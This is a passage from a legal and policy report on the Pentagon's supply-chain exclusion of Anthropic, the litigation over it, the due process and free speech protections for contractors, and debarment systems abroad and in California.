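The majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still signed an agreement with it in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI-powered weapons, and the negotiations continued. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use term. The judges accepted that his post contained "pungent statements", but thought most of it concerned that refusal. They concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

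Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same sequence. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. The private emails had stayed respectful. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and he and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public statement. In his memorandum, Michael repeatedly cited Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason to distrust the company. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal and the government's later interest in Mythos also made her doubt that officials really feared sabotage.

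The dates don't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the term or to its criticism of the Pentagon, because both came in the same statement on 26 February. If the government had only wanted a different contract, it could have stopped buying Claude and turned to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post on 27 February. It had no contractual reason to forbid an airline that also flies troops from using Claude for customer service, or to remove the model from the housing finance regulator. Those measures look like punishment, but they were not before the D.C. Circuit, which had to explain only why the Pentagon excluded Claude from its own supply chain. The refused term is a much more plausible explanation for that narrower decision.

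The government's arguments complicate even this explanation. In San Francisco, its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the company's exclusion. If she was right, the refused term can't be the whole reason for it. But Michael's email of 4 March suggests that signing would have solved the problem, and if so, it is hard to see why the government described Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

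The courts also asked slightly different legal questions. Judge Lin required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove it would have done the same anyway. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

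The day after Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer, the America First Policy Institute fellow, accepted one of her main points, that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That criticism is somewhat convincing, since she said little about how quickly the Pentagon would need new models. It is less convincing as a defense of the measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own systems.

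### What remains in force

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 is in force and has no end date. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The same three judges, including Henderson, did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. They weighed this concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The September ruling left the exclusion in place.

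Judge Lin's August ruling disposed of most of the other measures:

- **The section 3252 designation.** She found it unlawful and decided to set it aside.
- **Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.** The government conceded that no statute authorized it. Military contractors may do unrelated commercial work with the company.
- **Trump's order to all agencies.** She decided to forbid agencies to carry it out. They may still drop Claude for ordinary, lawful reasons, and no agency has to buy it.

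Judge Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for a few agencies that had not taken part, and rejected one claim against five others because they had taken only interim steps. She set out the terms of the permanent injunction in a separate order, and refused the government's request to delay it by a week.

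The status of the 180-day removal order is less clear. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon acted unlawfully when it relied on Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation to end its use of Claude. The 180 days would have run out at the beginning of September, between the two rulings. Whatever happened to the order, section 4713 separately lets the Pentagon refuse contracts with Anthropic and bar it from subcontracts on Pentagon work, so in practice the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

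Contractors also have to work out which uses of Claude are still allowed. According to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*, the Justice Department told the court in the California case that a contractor with a general license could use Claude to write software even for a Pentagon national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. But that assurance was about the section 3252 designation, which no longer applies. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote of a risk from integrating Claude into Pentagon systems "by the Department or its contractors", which could support a stricter rule.

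On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, rather than a panel of three judges, to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, though the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent. Even if they agree to rehear the case, the exclusion will continue unless they also suspend it.

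The government appealed Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. The Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Judge Lin then issued a permanent injunction in August, which probably made the appeal irrelevant because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. The government would have to challenge the August judgment itself, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

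## How far legal safeguards protect a vendor that refuses

An agency that dislikes a vendor's limits can usually let a subscription lapse or write a poor evaluation instead of acting as dramatically as Hegseth did against Anthropic, and nobody outside the agency may notice. Two constitutional protections help a vendor most when officials act openly and explain themselves badly. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause generally requires fair procedure before the government labels a company untrustworthy and bars it from government work. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for what it says.

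### The right to hear the charges and answer them

The Department of Agriculture barred a commodity trader, the Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation, from doing business with it for five years without a proper hearing. In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the trader. Judge Warren Burger, later chief justice, accepted that nobody has a right to government contracts, "but that cannot mean that the government can act arbitrarily". He required the agency to state specific charges, let the company answer them with evidence, and base its decision on the resulting record.

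In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), Judge Harry Edwards quoted Burger's words in a dispute over milk contracts. Old Dominion was a family company that sold almost entirely to US bases overseas. In 1979 it offered to supply Okinawa for about $1.4 million less than the winning bidder. The contracting officer rejected its bid for lack of integrity after reading an audit report that accused the company of overbilling. He spoke to its executives several times that week without mentioning the accusation. Another officer who saw the same report denied the company a contract in Yokohama. When Old Dominion went to court, the Pentagon formally suspended it on the morning of the hearing.

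Edwards held that when charges of dishonesty effectively bar a contractor from nearly all government work, the agency must first tell it the charges and let it respond. But he also found that the audit had given the officers a reasonable basis for distrust, so a chance to respond may not change the outcome.

These cases support the doctrine of de facto debarment. A supplier can prove it with an agency's statement that it will give the supplier no more work, or with conduct that shows the same thing. Trump's promise never to do business with Anthropic again is a very clear statement of this kind. Conduct is harder to prove, because an agency can give a different plausible reason each time it passes over a vendor. In one case against the Army Corps of Engineers, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed everything except the de facto debarment claim, so such claims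 can at least survive dismissal.

A second argument may suit AI vendors better. The Congressional Research Service's *Debarment and Suspension of Government* (2011) explains that an agency might violate the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions, if it excludes a contractor over facts it already knew when it found the contractor responsible enough for an award. A vendor that puts its usage restrictions in writing before the award could later point out that the agency knew about them when it awarded the contract.

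The strongest recent ruling on fair procedure involves Hesai, a Chinese company that makes lidar, the laser sensors used in cars. The Pentagon put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. Listed companies can't get Pentagon contracts or certain other federal money. That October, with a lawsuit pending, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, again without showing Hesai the evidence beforehand.

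In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on 18 August 2026, a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel held that the Pentagon violated due process by making its decision without first sharing its unclassified evidence and considering a reply. Judge Bradley Garcia's opinion applied the "stigma-plus" test, under which the government must have damaged the company's reputation and also taken away a legal right. Losing the right to compete for government contracts meets the second part of the test, even if the company cannot name a contract it wanted. The Pentagon could delay sharing the evidence and considering a reply only by showing a "particularized" need, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. The court also refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference.

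Five weeks later another panel of the same court ruled against Anthropic. It accepted notice given after the exclusion and treated any breach of the notice rule as harmless. The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because section 4713 allows notice to wait in an urgent case. But the urgency is hard to see, since Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. *Hesai* seems the better guide to what fair procedure should involve, and the conflict gives the full court another reason to consider Anthropic's petition.

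*Hesai* also has limits. Four days earlier, Garcia (2026) had also written the opinion in a case brought by the drone maker DJI. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that DJI's due process claim failed. DJI had argued only that the label broadly kept it out of its chosen business, which is much harder to show than a lost right to compete for contracts. Hesai won a fresh decision, but the court did not take it off the list.

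WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company on the same list, did better by attacking the Pentagon's facts. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the label to a scarlet letter. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient and temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the label against WuXi.

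### Protection from retaliation

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. As with public employees, courts weigh the value of the speech against the government's interest in running its operations. The same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Court ruled for a towing company that the city had removed from its list of towing companies after the owner refused to support the mayor's campaign.

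Both companies already worked for the government. The Court did not decide whether a bidder with no earlier relationship has the same protection, though some lower courts have extended it to companies denied new contracts. An AI developer seeking its first federal sale therefore has less certain protection than one that loses an existing government customer.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns government pressure applied through other companies. The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pushed insurers and banks to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech on the government's behalf. That principle bears directly on an order telling defense contractors to stop dealing with an AI company. On remand, however, a federal appeals court held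 in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the association's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the government to prove that it *would* have treated Anthropic the same way without the company's speech, not just that it *could* have. Judge Lin thought the *Umbehr* balancing test, which is more forgiving to the government, did not apply, because barring a company from business with all agencies and from private dealings with contractors goes far beyond an ordinary buyer's decision. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

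Her reasoning implies that courts would review a smaller sanction more leniently. If the Pentagon had merely ended its own agreement, it would have been acting as a buyer, and the *Umbehr* balancing test would have applied.

The tone of an official's statements also affects how well a vendor is protected. Lin distinguished the case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an order against federal employees' unions. The hostile remarks about the unions were in talking points issued with that order, not in the order itself, and the appeals court thought the government would have acted anyway. Hegseth, by contrast, put his insults in the same post as his instructions. A more careful official would leave a vendor with far less evidence of retaliation.

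### From a lapsed option to a supply-chain exclusion

The usual routes to review differ considerably from tool to tool.

| Tool | Who can review it | How much the reviewer defers | What the vendor can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option not renewed | A contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims; possibly a district court for a retaliation claim | Almost completely, unless the vendor shows bad faith or an abuse of discretion | Perhaps some money; rarely the renewal |
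| Low rating | A higher agency official, then a board or the Court of Federal Claims | Heavily; asks whether the rating was arbitrary | A new evaluation, usually without a guaranteed score |
| Non-responsibility finding | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | Heavily; asks about bad faith or a reasonable basis | A new award decision, or the cost of bidding |
| Suspension | A federal district court | Moderately; checks procedure and adequate evidence | An order lifting it; no lost profits |
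| Debarment | A federal district court | Moderately; checks procedure and the fuller record | An order lifting it; no lost profits |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A district court for section 3252; only the D.C. Circuit for section 4713, within 60 days | Heavily on security judgments, less on the meaning of the statute | An order setting it aside, or a fresh decision |

An option gives the government the right to extend a contract, and the government normally owes the contractor no explanation if it lets the contract end instead. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. He was trying to show that Hegseth had a milder choice, but he was also conceding the government's easiest way to drop a vendor that refuses.

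If the government's real reason for acting against a vendor is the vendor's speech, *Umbehr* should help, but the vendor may struggle to find the right court. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, cannot hear a claim that rests on the First Amendment alone. A district court can, but the government may argue that the vendor is really trying to enforce a contract and must sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a provisional order about research grants in August 2025. To stay in district court, a vendor would have to challenge the punishment without asking for the contract back, even though it may want the contract.

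A vendor can challenge a low rating, but winning may not achieve much because judges and boards are generally unwilling to write a new rating themselves. In *Todd Construction v. United States* (2011), an appeals court confirmed that contractors can challenge their evaluations in the Court of Federal Claims, but it upheld the dismissal of the contractor's case. The Contract Disputes Act, which allows these challenges and those over options, generally does not cover other transaction agreements like those the Pentagon made with AI developers in 2025.

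Judge Edwards described review of a non-responsibility finding as "very narrow". A bidder would normally have to prove "bad faith or lack of any reasonable basis", which would be difficult for an AI vendor that had refused to fix a documented problem, even if it suspected the officer's motives.

Suspension and debarment harm a company more, but they leave a written notice, a record and a decision for a judge to examine, so even small procedural failures can matter. A court blocked the Pentagon's debarment of a company called Precision partly because officials had not given it a meeting it requested, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Debarment Enjoined Due to Procedural Missteps* (2022). The court thought this probably violated both the Administrative Procedure Act and due process. A vendor that clears its name may still suffer, because the government's public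 archive keeps records of old suspensions and of proposed debarments that never took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Scarlet Letter* (2016) argues that the archive may itself violate due process.

Legal protection therefore tends to be weakest against the least public tools, though these usually do less harm too. Section 4713 is an exception because it produced a public label and a very damaging exclusion, yet the vendor could go to only one court, which deferred heavily. An official who wanted to exclude a vendor with the least legal risk would probably avoid debarment, which has the fullest procedure, and either let a contract lapse or use section 4713.

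Several civilian agencies told Judge Lin that in removing Claude they had "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping" by choosing among optional models. She disagreed, because one agency after another had said it was carrying out the president's order. The argument might well have worked if each agency had waited a few months and cited price. Haste also hurt the Pentagon's case. Its written justification was ready one business day after Hegseth's post, and Lin contrasted this with an earlier Supreme Court case in which an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision.

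### The vendor that says nothing in public

An AI developer might privately tell the Pentagon that it won't accept an any-lawful-use term and explain why, without ever mentioning the matter to a journalist. If the Pentagon then excluded the developer, Judge Lin's ruling on speech would help it less than it helped Anthropic.

The government told the judge that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without any public statement. She did not believe this, given how often officials had complained about Anthropic's behavior in the press. The claim would be much easier to accept if a vendor had refused silently, because there would be no press coverage to complain about. That vendor's position is weaker still under the D.C. Circuit majority's view. According to Reason, the majority treated refusing an essential contract term as a sufficient reason for exclusion and held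 that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue the relationship.

The vendor could argue that its private objections were also speech. Lin did count what Anthropic told the Pentagon "privately and publicly" about its limits as protected. But in contractor cases, courts also ask whether the speech concerned a public issue, and an attempt to reach the public helps show that it did. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* describes Anthropic's claim as covering both expressing its limits and sticking to them, but only expressing them is clearly speech.

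*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) suggests how a court might treat a vendor's refusal of a contract term. Law schools had restricted military recruiters in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members, and Congress threatened their universities' federal funding. The Supreme Court held that the restrictions were conduct rather than speech, because an observer would not understand the protest unless the schools explained it. Such a refusal looks much the same. A vendor might argue that training a model to decline certain tasks is itself expressive, but Lin did not rule on Anthropic's broader theories of viewpoint discrimination, and the argument remains largely untested.

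A vendor that stays silent still has other protections. Due process does not depend on speech, so *Hesai* should entitle the vendor to see the unclassified evidence and respond before officials label it a risk, unless they can show a specific need to hurry. The vendor can also argue that its conduct does not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. If officials propose debarment, it can cite the FAR's ban on using debarment as punishment. If its existing contract contains the restriction, the vendor does not breach the contract by insisting on it.

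The vendor must still be open with its customer, as Anthropic was. A developer that quietly trained a model to sabotage military work, or hid a restriction until someone ran into it, would look much more like the threat Congress wrote section 3252 to address.

Together, these rules give a vendor a legal reason to publicize its refusal. This incentive is odd because public argument makes it harder for either side to back down, and Under Secretary Michael treated Anthropic's publicity as grounds for distrust. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues more broadly that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That warning applies most to vendors that don't publicize their refusals.

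### The law firms and Harvard

Law firms faced this sort of pressure before AI companies did. In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against five large firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances or put them under review, limited their access to federal buildings, and required agencies to end contracts with the firms where the law allowed. Agencies also had to make government contractors disclose any business they did with the firms.

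The White House accused the firms of damaging elections or misusing the legal system, and of discriminating by race through diversity programs. It also said some could not be trusted with the nation's secrets. The orders cited actions the president disliked, including Perkins Coie's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and WilmerHale's hiring of Robert Mueller, who had investigated Trump's links with Russia.

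Four of the firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four federal judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, ruled the orders against them unconstitutional. The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, so those rulings could still be overturned. Paul Weiss settled instead, offering $40 million of free legal work for causes it shared with the administration, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight more firms reached agreements without receiving an order, bringing the total promised to $940 million.

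Harvard's case is closer to formal debarment. On 29 September 2025, the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services referred the university to the department's suspension and debarment official. The office said Harvard had violated civil rights law by being deliberately indifferent to harassment of Jewish and Israeli students. The concern had some basis, since a Harvard task force had described serious antisemitism on campus.

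The timing made the referral look like pressure. Harvard had publicly rejected the administration's demands about its governance, hiring and admissions, and the government had then cut off more than $2 billion in research funding. On 3 September, less than four weeks before the referral, federal judge Allison Burroughs in Boston ruled that the cuts were unlawful retaliation and called the government's concern about antisemitism a "smokescreen".

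No debarment followed in the next several months, and a referral alone does not exclude anyone. It can still frighten research partners and lenders, and a court may consider it too early to review. Harvard also had a stronger speech claim than most AI vendors would, because the demands it refused touched on what its scholars teach and believe, whereas a developer that won't let the Pentagon use its model for surveillance is arguing about a product.

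### Whether other suppliers have changed their behavior

Lin described a risk that the measures against Anthropic would discourage other companies from speaking. Four technology trade associations told her of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and their members feared similar treatment. A group of 38 people who work in AI wrote that the measures would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. Both groups were supporting Anthropic in court, so they had reason to stress the damage.

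Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*, published within a week of the first injunction on 26 March 2026, reports contractors' own accounts. One person in technology contracting described growing worry about "contractual retribution". This source said companies feared the administration would use suspension and debarment against those out of step with its priorities, and that officials might treat a company's past public positions as a matter of integrity. Another source said members kept asking for official guidance, but there was none.

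These accounts name only one company, Labrynth, which builds software for permits and compliance. Its head of product, Harold Schultz Neto, said it had moved its customers' products from Claude to Google's Gemini, while still using Claude internally for coding and design. Labrynth did change its behavior, but it was complying with a published order, so the switch doesn't show that it became less willing to say no to the government.

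The remaining evidence is weaker. The other industry sources were anonymous and described fears more than decisions, and nobody reported dropping a safety restriction. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology only predicted that the General Services Administration's draft contract terms could leave vendors "reticent to push back when their products are used unsafely". A senior official gave a more favorable explanation: the government wanted to be a "disciplined buyer", and most companies were adapting.

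There are also signs that people kept speaking out. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, though only in their personal capacities, and neither company filed one. The companies may have been afraid, or just reluctant to help a competitor. Perkins Coie, which had fought an executive order against it, represented the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and four other groups in their brief for Anthropic. Anthropic also kept arguing in public, as the government pointed out, although Lin thought it could do so because of her injunction.

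The law firms provide better evidence because they changed their behavior publicly. Nine firms with excellent lawyers promised free work instead of going to court, eight of them before an order had named them. The firms that sued all won in the district courts, so the firms that settled were probably not worried mainly about the law. They could have lost important clients while waiting for a ruling. An AI vendor with nervous business customers might make the same calculation, though this is an inference from a different industry. The companies most affected by fear are also the least likely to admit it, so the true effect could be considerably larger than the public evidence shows.

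At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Under *Umbehr* the answer is fairly clearly yes, and a contractor following the case could reasonably find his hesitation worrying.

### Leaving the government market

The simplest reply is that a vendor unable to accept the Pentagon's terms can decline the work and keep its principles. Taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a product whose maker won't let officials use it as they need, and the vendor loses only business it was never entitled to.

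This argument works well for a lapsed option or a lost competition. It also partly applies to an ordinary debarment, which doesn't restrict a company's private sales and so might hardly affect a developer with few government customers.

Declining government work does not protect a company from measures aimed at its private customers. Anthropic offered to withdraw, but Hegseth still tried to cut it off from every company that did business with the military. Trump's orders against law firms worked similarly, because a client with government contracts had to disclose that it used the firm and could guess that those contracts might be at risk.

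The courts have so far blocked the widest measures, including Hegseth's ban on private dealings, and *Vullo* gives a company a strong claim when officials use its customers to punish its speech. Narrower exclusions can still affect private sales. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's power to keep Claude out of its systems even when a contractor put it there, so a developer with no government contract could lose business from a defense company. Restrictions on "Chinese military companies" are also extending down the supply chain. From 2027, contractors may not supply the Pentagon with certain products that contain listed companies' goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best Value Awards* (2026).

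The government may also refuse to let the vendor leave. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to, and a court had upheld the move, the vendor could not have declined the work.

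## Rules in other jurisdictions and proposals for reform

US agencies can exclude a supplier before hearing its response. Several other systems require more steps first, which makes it harder for an official to exclude a company out of anger, and some also have clearer grounds for acting on unsafe conduct. These systems offer tested alternatives to parts of the American design, though none was written with frontier AI in mind.

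| System | Who decides | Main grounds | What the public sees | How a supplier returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A minister for the central list; each buyer for its own contracts | Convictions, professional misconduct, poor performance, national security | The list, investigation reports and some performance results | Evidence of reform, or removal from the list after a material change |
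| European Union | Each public buyer, under national law | Convictions, unpaid taxes, grave misconduct, serious failures on earlier contracts | Varies by country | Proof of reform, which the buyer must accept if it is sufficient |
| World Bank | A suspension and debarment officer, then an outside board | Fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion, obstruction | Names of debarred companies and reasoned decisions | Usually by meeting conditions that a compliance officer checks |
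| Australia (federal) | Each agency, with guidance from the Department of Finance | Ethical failures, under a supplier code and contract terms | Little beyond official announcements | Negotiation with the Department of Finance |
| California (planned) | State agencies | Court findings that a company unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties | Not settled | Not settled |

### The United Kingdom's central list

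The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025 and created one public debarment list for the whole country. Officials in the Debarment Review Service investigate referrals and make recommendations, but a minister decides whom to list. If the ground for listing is mandatory, public buyers must exclude the supplier "except in very limited circumstances", as Local Government Lawyer puts it. If the ground is discretionary, each buyer must consider the listing but may still award the supplier the contract.

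Most mandatory grounds are criminal convictions or serious tax and cartel violations. The discretionary grounds are more relevant to AI. One is professional misconduct, which includes a serious breach of the ethical or professional standards that apply to a supplier, "whether those standards are mandatory or not". A British official could therefore argue that a developer committed misconduct by ignoring a testing standard it had publicly adopted, but would still have to show that the breach cast doubt on the company's integrity and that the problem was continuing or likely to happen again. An American official would probably need the FAR's catch-all for the same case.

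Poor performance is a separate ground for exclusion, which applies if a supplier performed a public contract unsatisfactorily, had a proper opportunity to improve and didn't. The Act also requires buyers to publish some of the evidence. For most contracts above £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators, assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the results. Buyers must also publish a notice when a serious breach leads to termination or damages.

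Only officials and the contractor can see American ratings, so the British approach should make it easier for journalists and researchers to notice a buyer that keeps praising a bad product. But a buyer could still choose three indicators about uptime and response speed and learn nothing about safety. A cheap chatbot subscription would also fall far below the £5 million threshold. And if a contract required the vendor to support every lawful use, a refusal on safety grounds could count as poor performance in Britain as easily as in the United States.

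British law handles subcontractors better. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to the UK Procurement Regime in 2025* notes that the Act also applies to them, so an AI developer on the debarment list could not expect to avoid checks by selling through a reseller.

The timing also favors the supplier. After deciding to list a company, the minister must wait eight working days, during which the company can ask a court to suspend the decision. In the United States, even a proposal to debar takes effect at once. On a later appeal, though, a British court can overturn the listing only for a material mistake of law, so a minister who misjudged the facts about an AI model might well win. National security is also among the grounds for listing, and a minister who wanted to punish a vendor would probably use that ground first.

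#### The Grenfell investigations

The first cases under the Act concern product safety. Two days after it took effect, a minister announced investigations into possible professional misconduct by seven organizations connected with the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. Parallel Parliament's *Procurement Act 2023* (2025) reproduces the statement, which names the cladding maker Arconic and the insulation maker Kingspan, among others. A public inquiry had already found "systematic dishonesty" by companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, including in how they tested and marketed their products. An AI developer that misled buyers about its safety tests would be in a similar position.

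McFadden (2025), the minister then responsible, said in a statement, *Grenfell Tower*, that all seven organisations had received formal notices. But in July 2025 the government paused the investigations at the request of the police and prosecutors, to protect the criminal case (Specification Online, *Investigation into organisations criticised by the Grenfell Tower Inquiry paused*, 2025).

The pause has a good reason, which is to keep a procurement inquiry from damaging a manslaughter trial. But the worst safety failures are the most likely to lead to prosecution, so a debarment system that pauses for prosecutors may be slowest where the harm was greatest. Cullen argues in *Grenfell and debarment* that the pause leaves local buyers responsible for public money but unable to do much, because neither the misconduct ground nor the poor-performance ground works for them in this case. American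 suspension fills that gap by excluding a company while a legal proceeding runs. The British government has no equivalent that covers every buyer, and it would probably want one for AI, because a developer may replace its models several times before a trial begins.

### The European Union's right to reform

The EU has no central debarment list for national contracts. Its 2014 procurement directive requires public buyers to exclude companies with final convictions for offenses such as fraud and corruption. It also lets member states add optional grounds, including grave professional misconduct, serious misrepresentation in a bid, and significant or persistent failures on an earlier public contract that led to termination or damages.

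A company that falls under one of these grounds can generally avoid exclusion by "self-cleaning". It must show that it has paid or promised compensation, cooperated actively with investigators, and changed its staff, organization or technology enough to prevent a repeat. If the evidence is sufficient, the buyer may not exclude it. American officials weigh many of the same facts but have more discretion under the FAR. A company that does not self-clean can be excluded for at most five years after a conviction, or three years after the event that triggered an optional ground, unless a court judgment sets a different period.

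Breaking the EU's AI Act is not itself a ground for exclusion. The directive has a ground for violations of environmental, social and labor law, but the AI Act doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories, so a buyer would more likely rely on the ground of grave professional misconduct. In *Forposta* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice read that phrase to cover wrongful conduct that damages a company's professional credibility, normally involving intent or fairly serious negligence. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine for deliberately hiding test results would be good evidence of misconduct, but a fine for submitting a document late probably wouldn't be.

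This link between a regulator and a buyer, which requires a safety law, seems better than the American arrangement. The regulator, as the specialist, decides whether the developer broke that law, and the purchasing official decides only how that finding affects a contract.

Self-cleaning is of little use to a vendor that refuses a use on principle, because reforming would mean giving up the principle. But such a vendor would seldom need the procedure, since a buyer can turn down a bid that rejects an essential contract term, and rejecting the term is not misconduct. Each buyer also decides separately, so one ministry can't shut the vendor out of the whole continent. For the same reason, a reckless developer excluded in one country can keep selling in others.

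Suppliers have weaker protections in defense purchases. A separate 2009 EU directive lets a buyer exclude a supplier that is not reliable enough to avoid risks to national security, and the buyer may use protected intelligence sources as evidence. A European defense ministry in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic would probably use that power.

### The World Bank's separate adjudicators

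The World Bank lends governments money for roads, hospitals and computer systems, and it can bar companies from the contracts it finances. Its Integrity Vice Presidency investigates accusations and presents its evidence to the Suspension and Debarment Officer, who recommends a sanction if they find the accusation more likely than not to be true. If the company contests the recommendation, the case goes to a Sanctions Board of seven people from outside the Bank. The board reviews the case afresh and publishes its reasons.

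The usual sanction is debarment with conditional release. The company is barred for a minimum period, often three years, and can return only when an Integrity Compliance Officer is satisfied that it has met the conditions, such as building a working compliance program. Other development banks generally also enforce debarments of more than a year, under a 2010 agreement.

Under this procedure, Emil Michael could hardly have assessed Anthropic while negotiating with it, and Hegseth could hardly have announced the outcome first. The Bank's grounds are much less useful for AI safety. Fraud includes reckless misrepresentation, so it would cover a false claim in a bid about testing. But none of the five grounds would cover a dangerous model that its maker described honestly.

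One drawback of the Bank's independence is that national courts generally can't review its decisions, so a company that loses before the Sanctions Board has no further appeal. An American system could keep the separate adjudicators and still allow appeals to a court.

### Australia after PwC

Australia dealt with its best-known supplier scandal without formally debarring anyone. In 2023 the public learned that a partner at the consulting firm PwC, who was advising the Treasury on laws against tax avoidance, had shared confidential plans with colleagues. PwC used the information to win clients. The federal government had no general debarment procedure, so the Department of Finance told agencies to weigh the firm's ethics when awarding work. PwC sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar and agreed not to seek new federal work while the department investigated. PwC could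 bid again from mid-2025.

The result was severe, and the government achieved it mainly through publicity and negotiation. This informal approach let the government act on an ethical failure that might not have fitted any statutory ground. But a less guilty supplier would have had no charge to answer, no deadline and no obvious decision to appeal. Australia has since adopted a supplier code of conduct and contract terms that require suppliers to report adverse findings against them. The state of Western Australia went further and has had a formal debarment system since 2022.

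Hollingworth reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare hack in a speech at the United Nations, but there is no public sign that the government barred OpenAI from contracts. A ban would hardly have affected OpenAI's behavior, because the company had little government business to lose. Startup Daily reports that its first two federal contracts were worth A$50,000 and A$25,000, small enough that the agencies didn't have to hold a competition and invited only OpenAI. A reporting duty in those contracts might have helped more, but only if it covered harm to any Australian agency, not just the customer.

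### California and other states

California has gone furthest among the US states, but most of its plan is not yet in force. Governor Newsom's March order asked officials to recommend vendor certifications and new suspension rules by late July. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest in its ambition" for that reason. Newsom's next AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September, mentions the March order but announces no finished certification.

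The certifications would resemble questionnaires, which vendors have tended to fill with marketing. In September Newsom signed two laws that could make the answers more reliable. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations. If state buyers asked for a verifier's report instead of the vendor's own account, companies would find it much harder to pass with vague wording.

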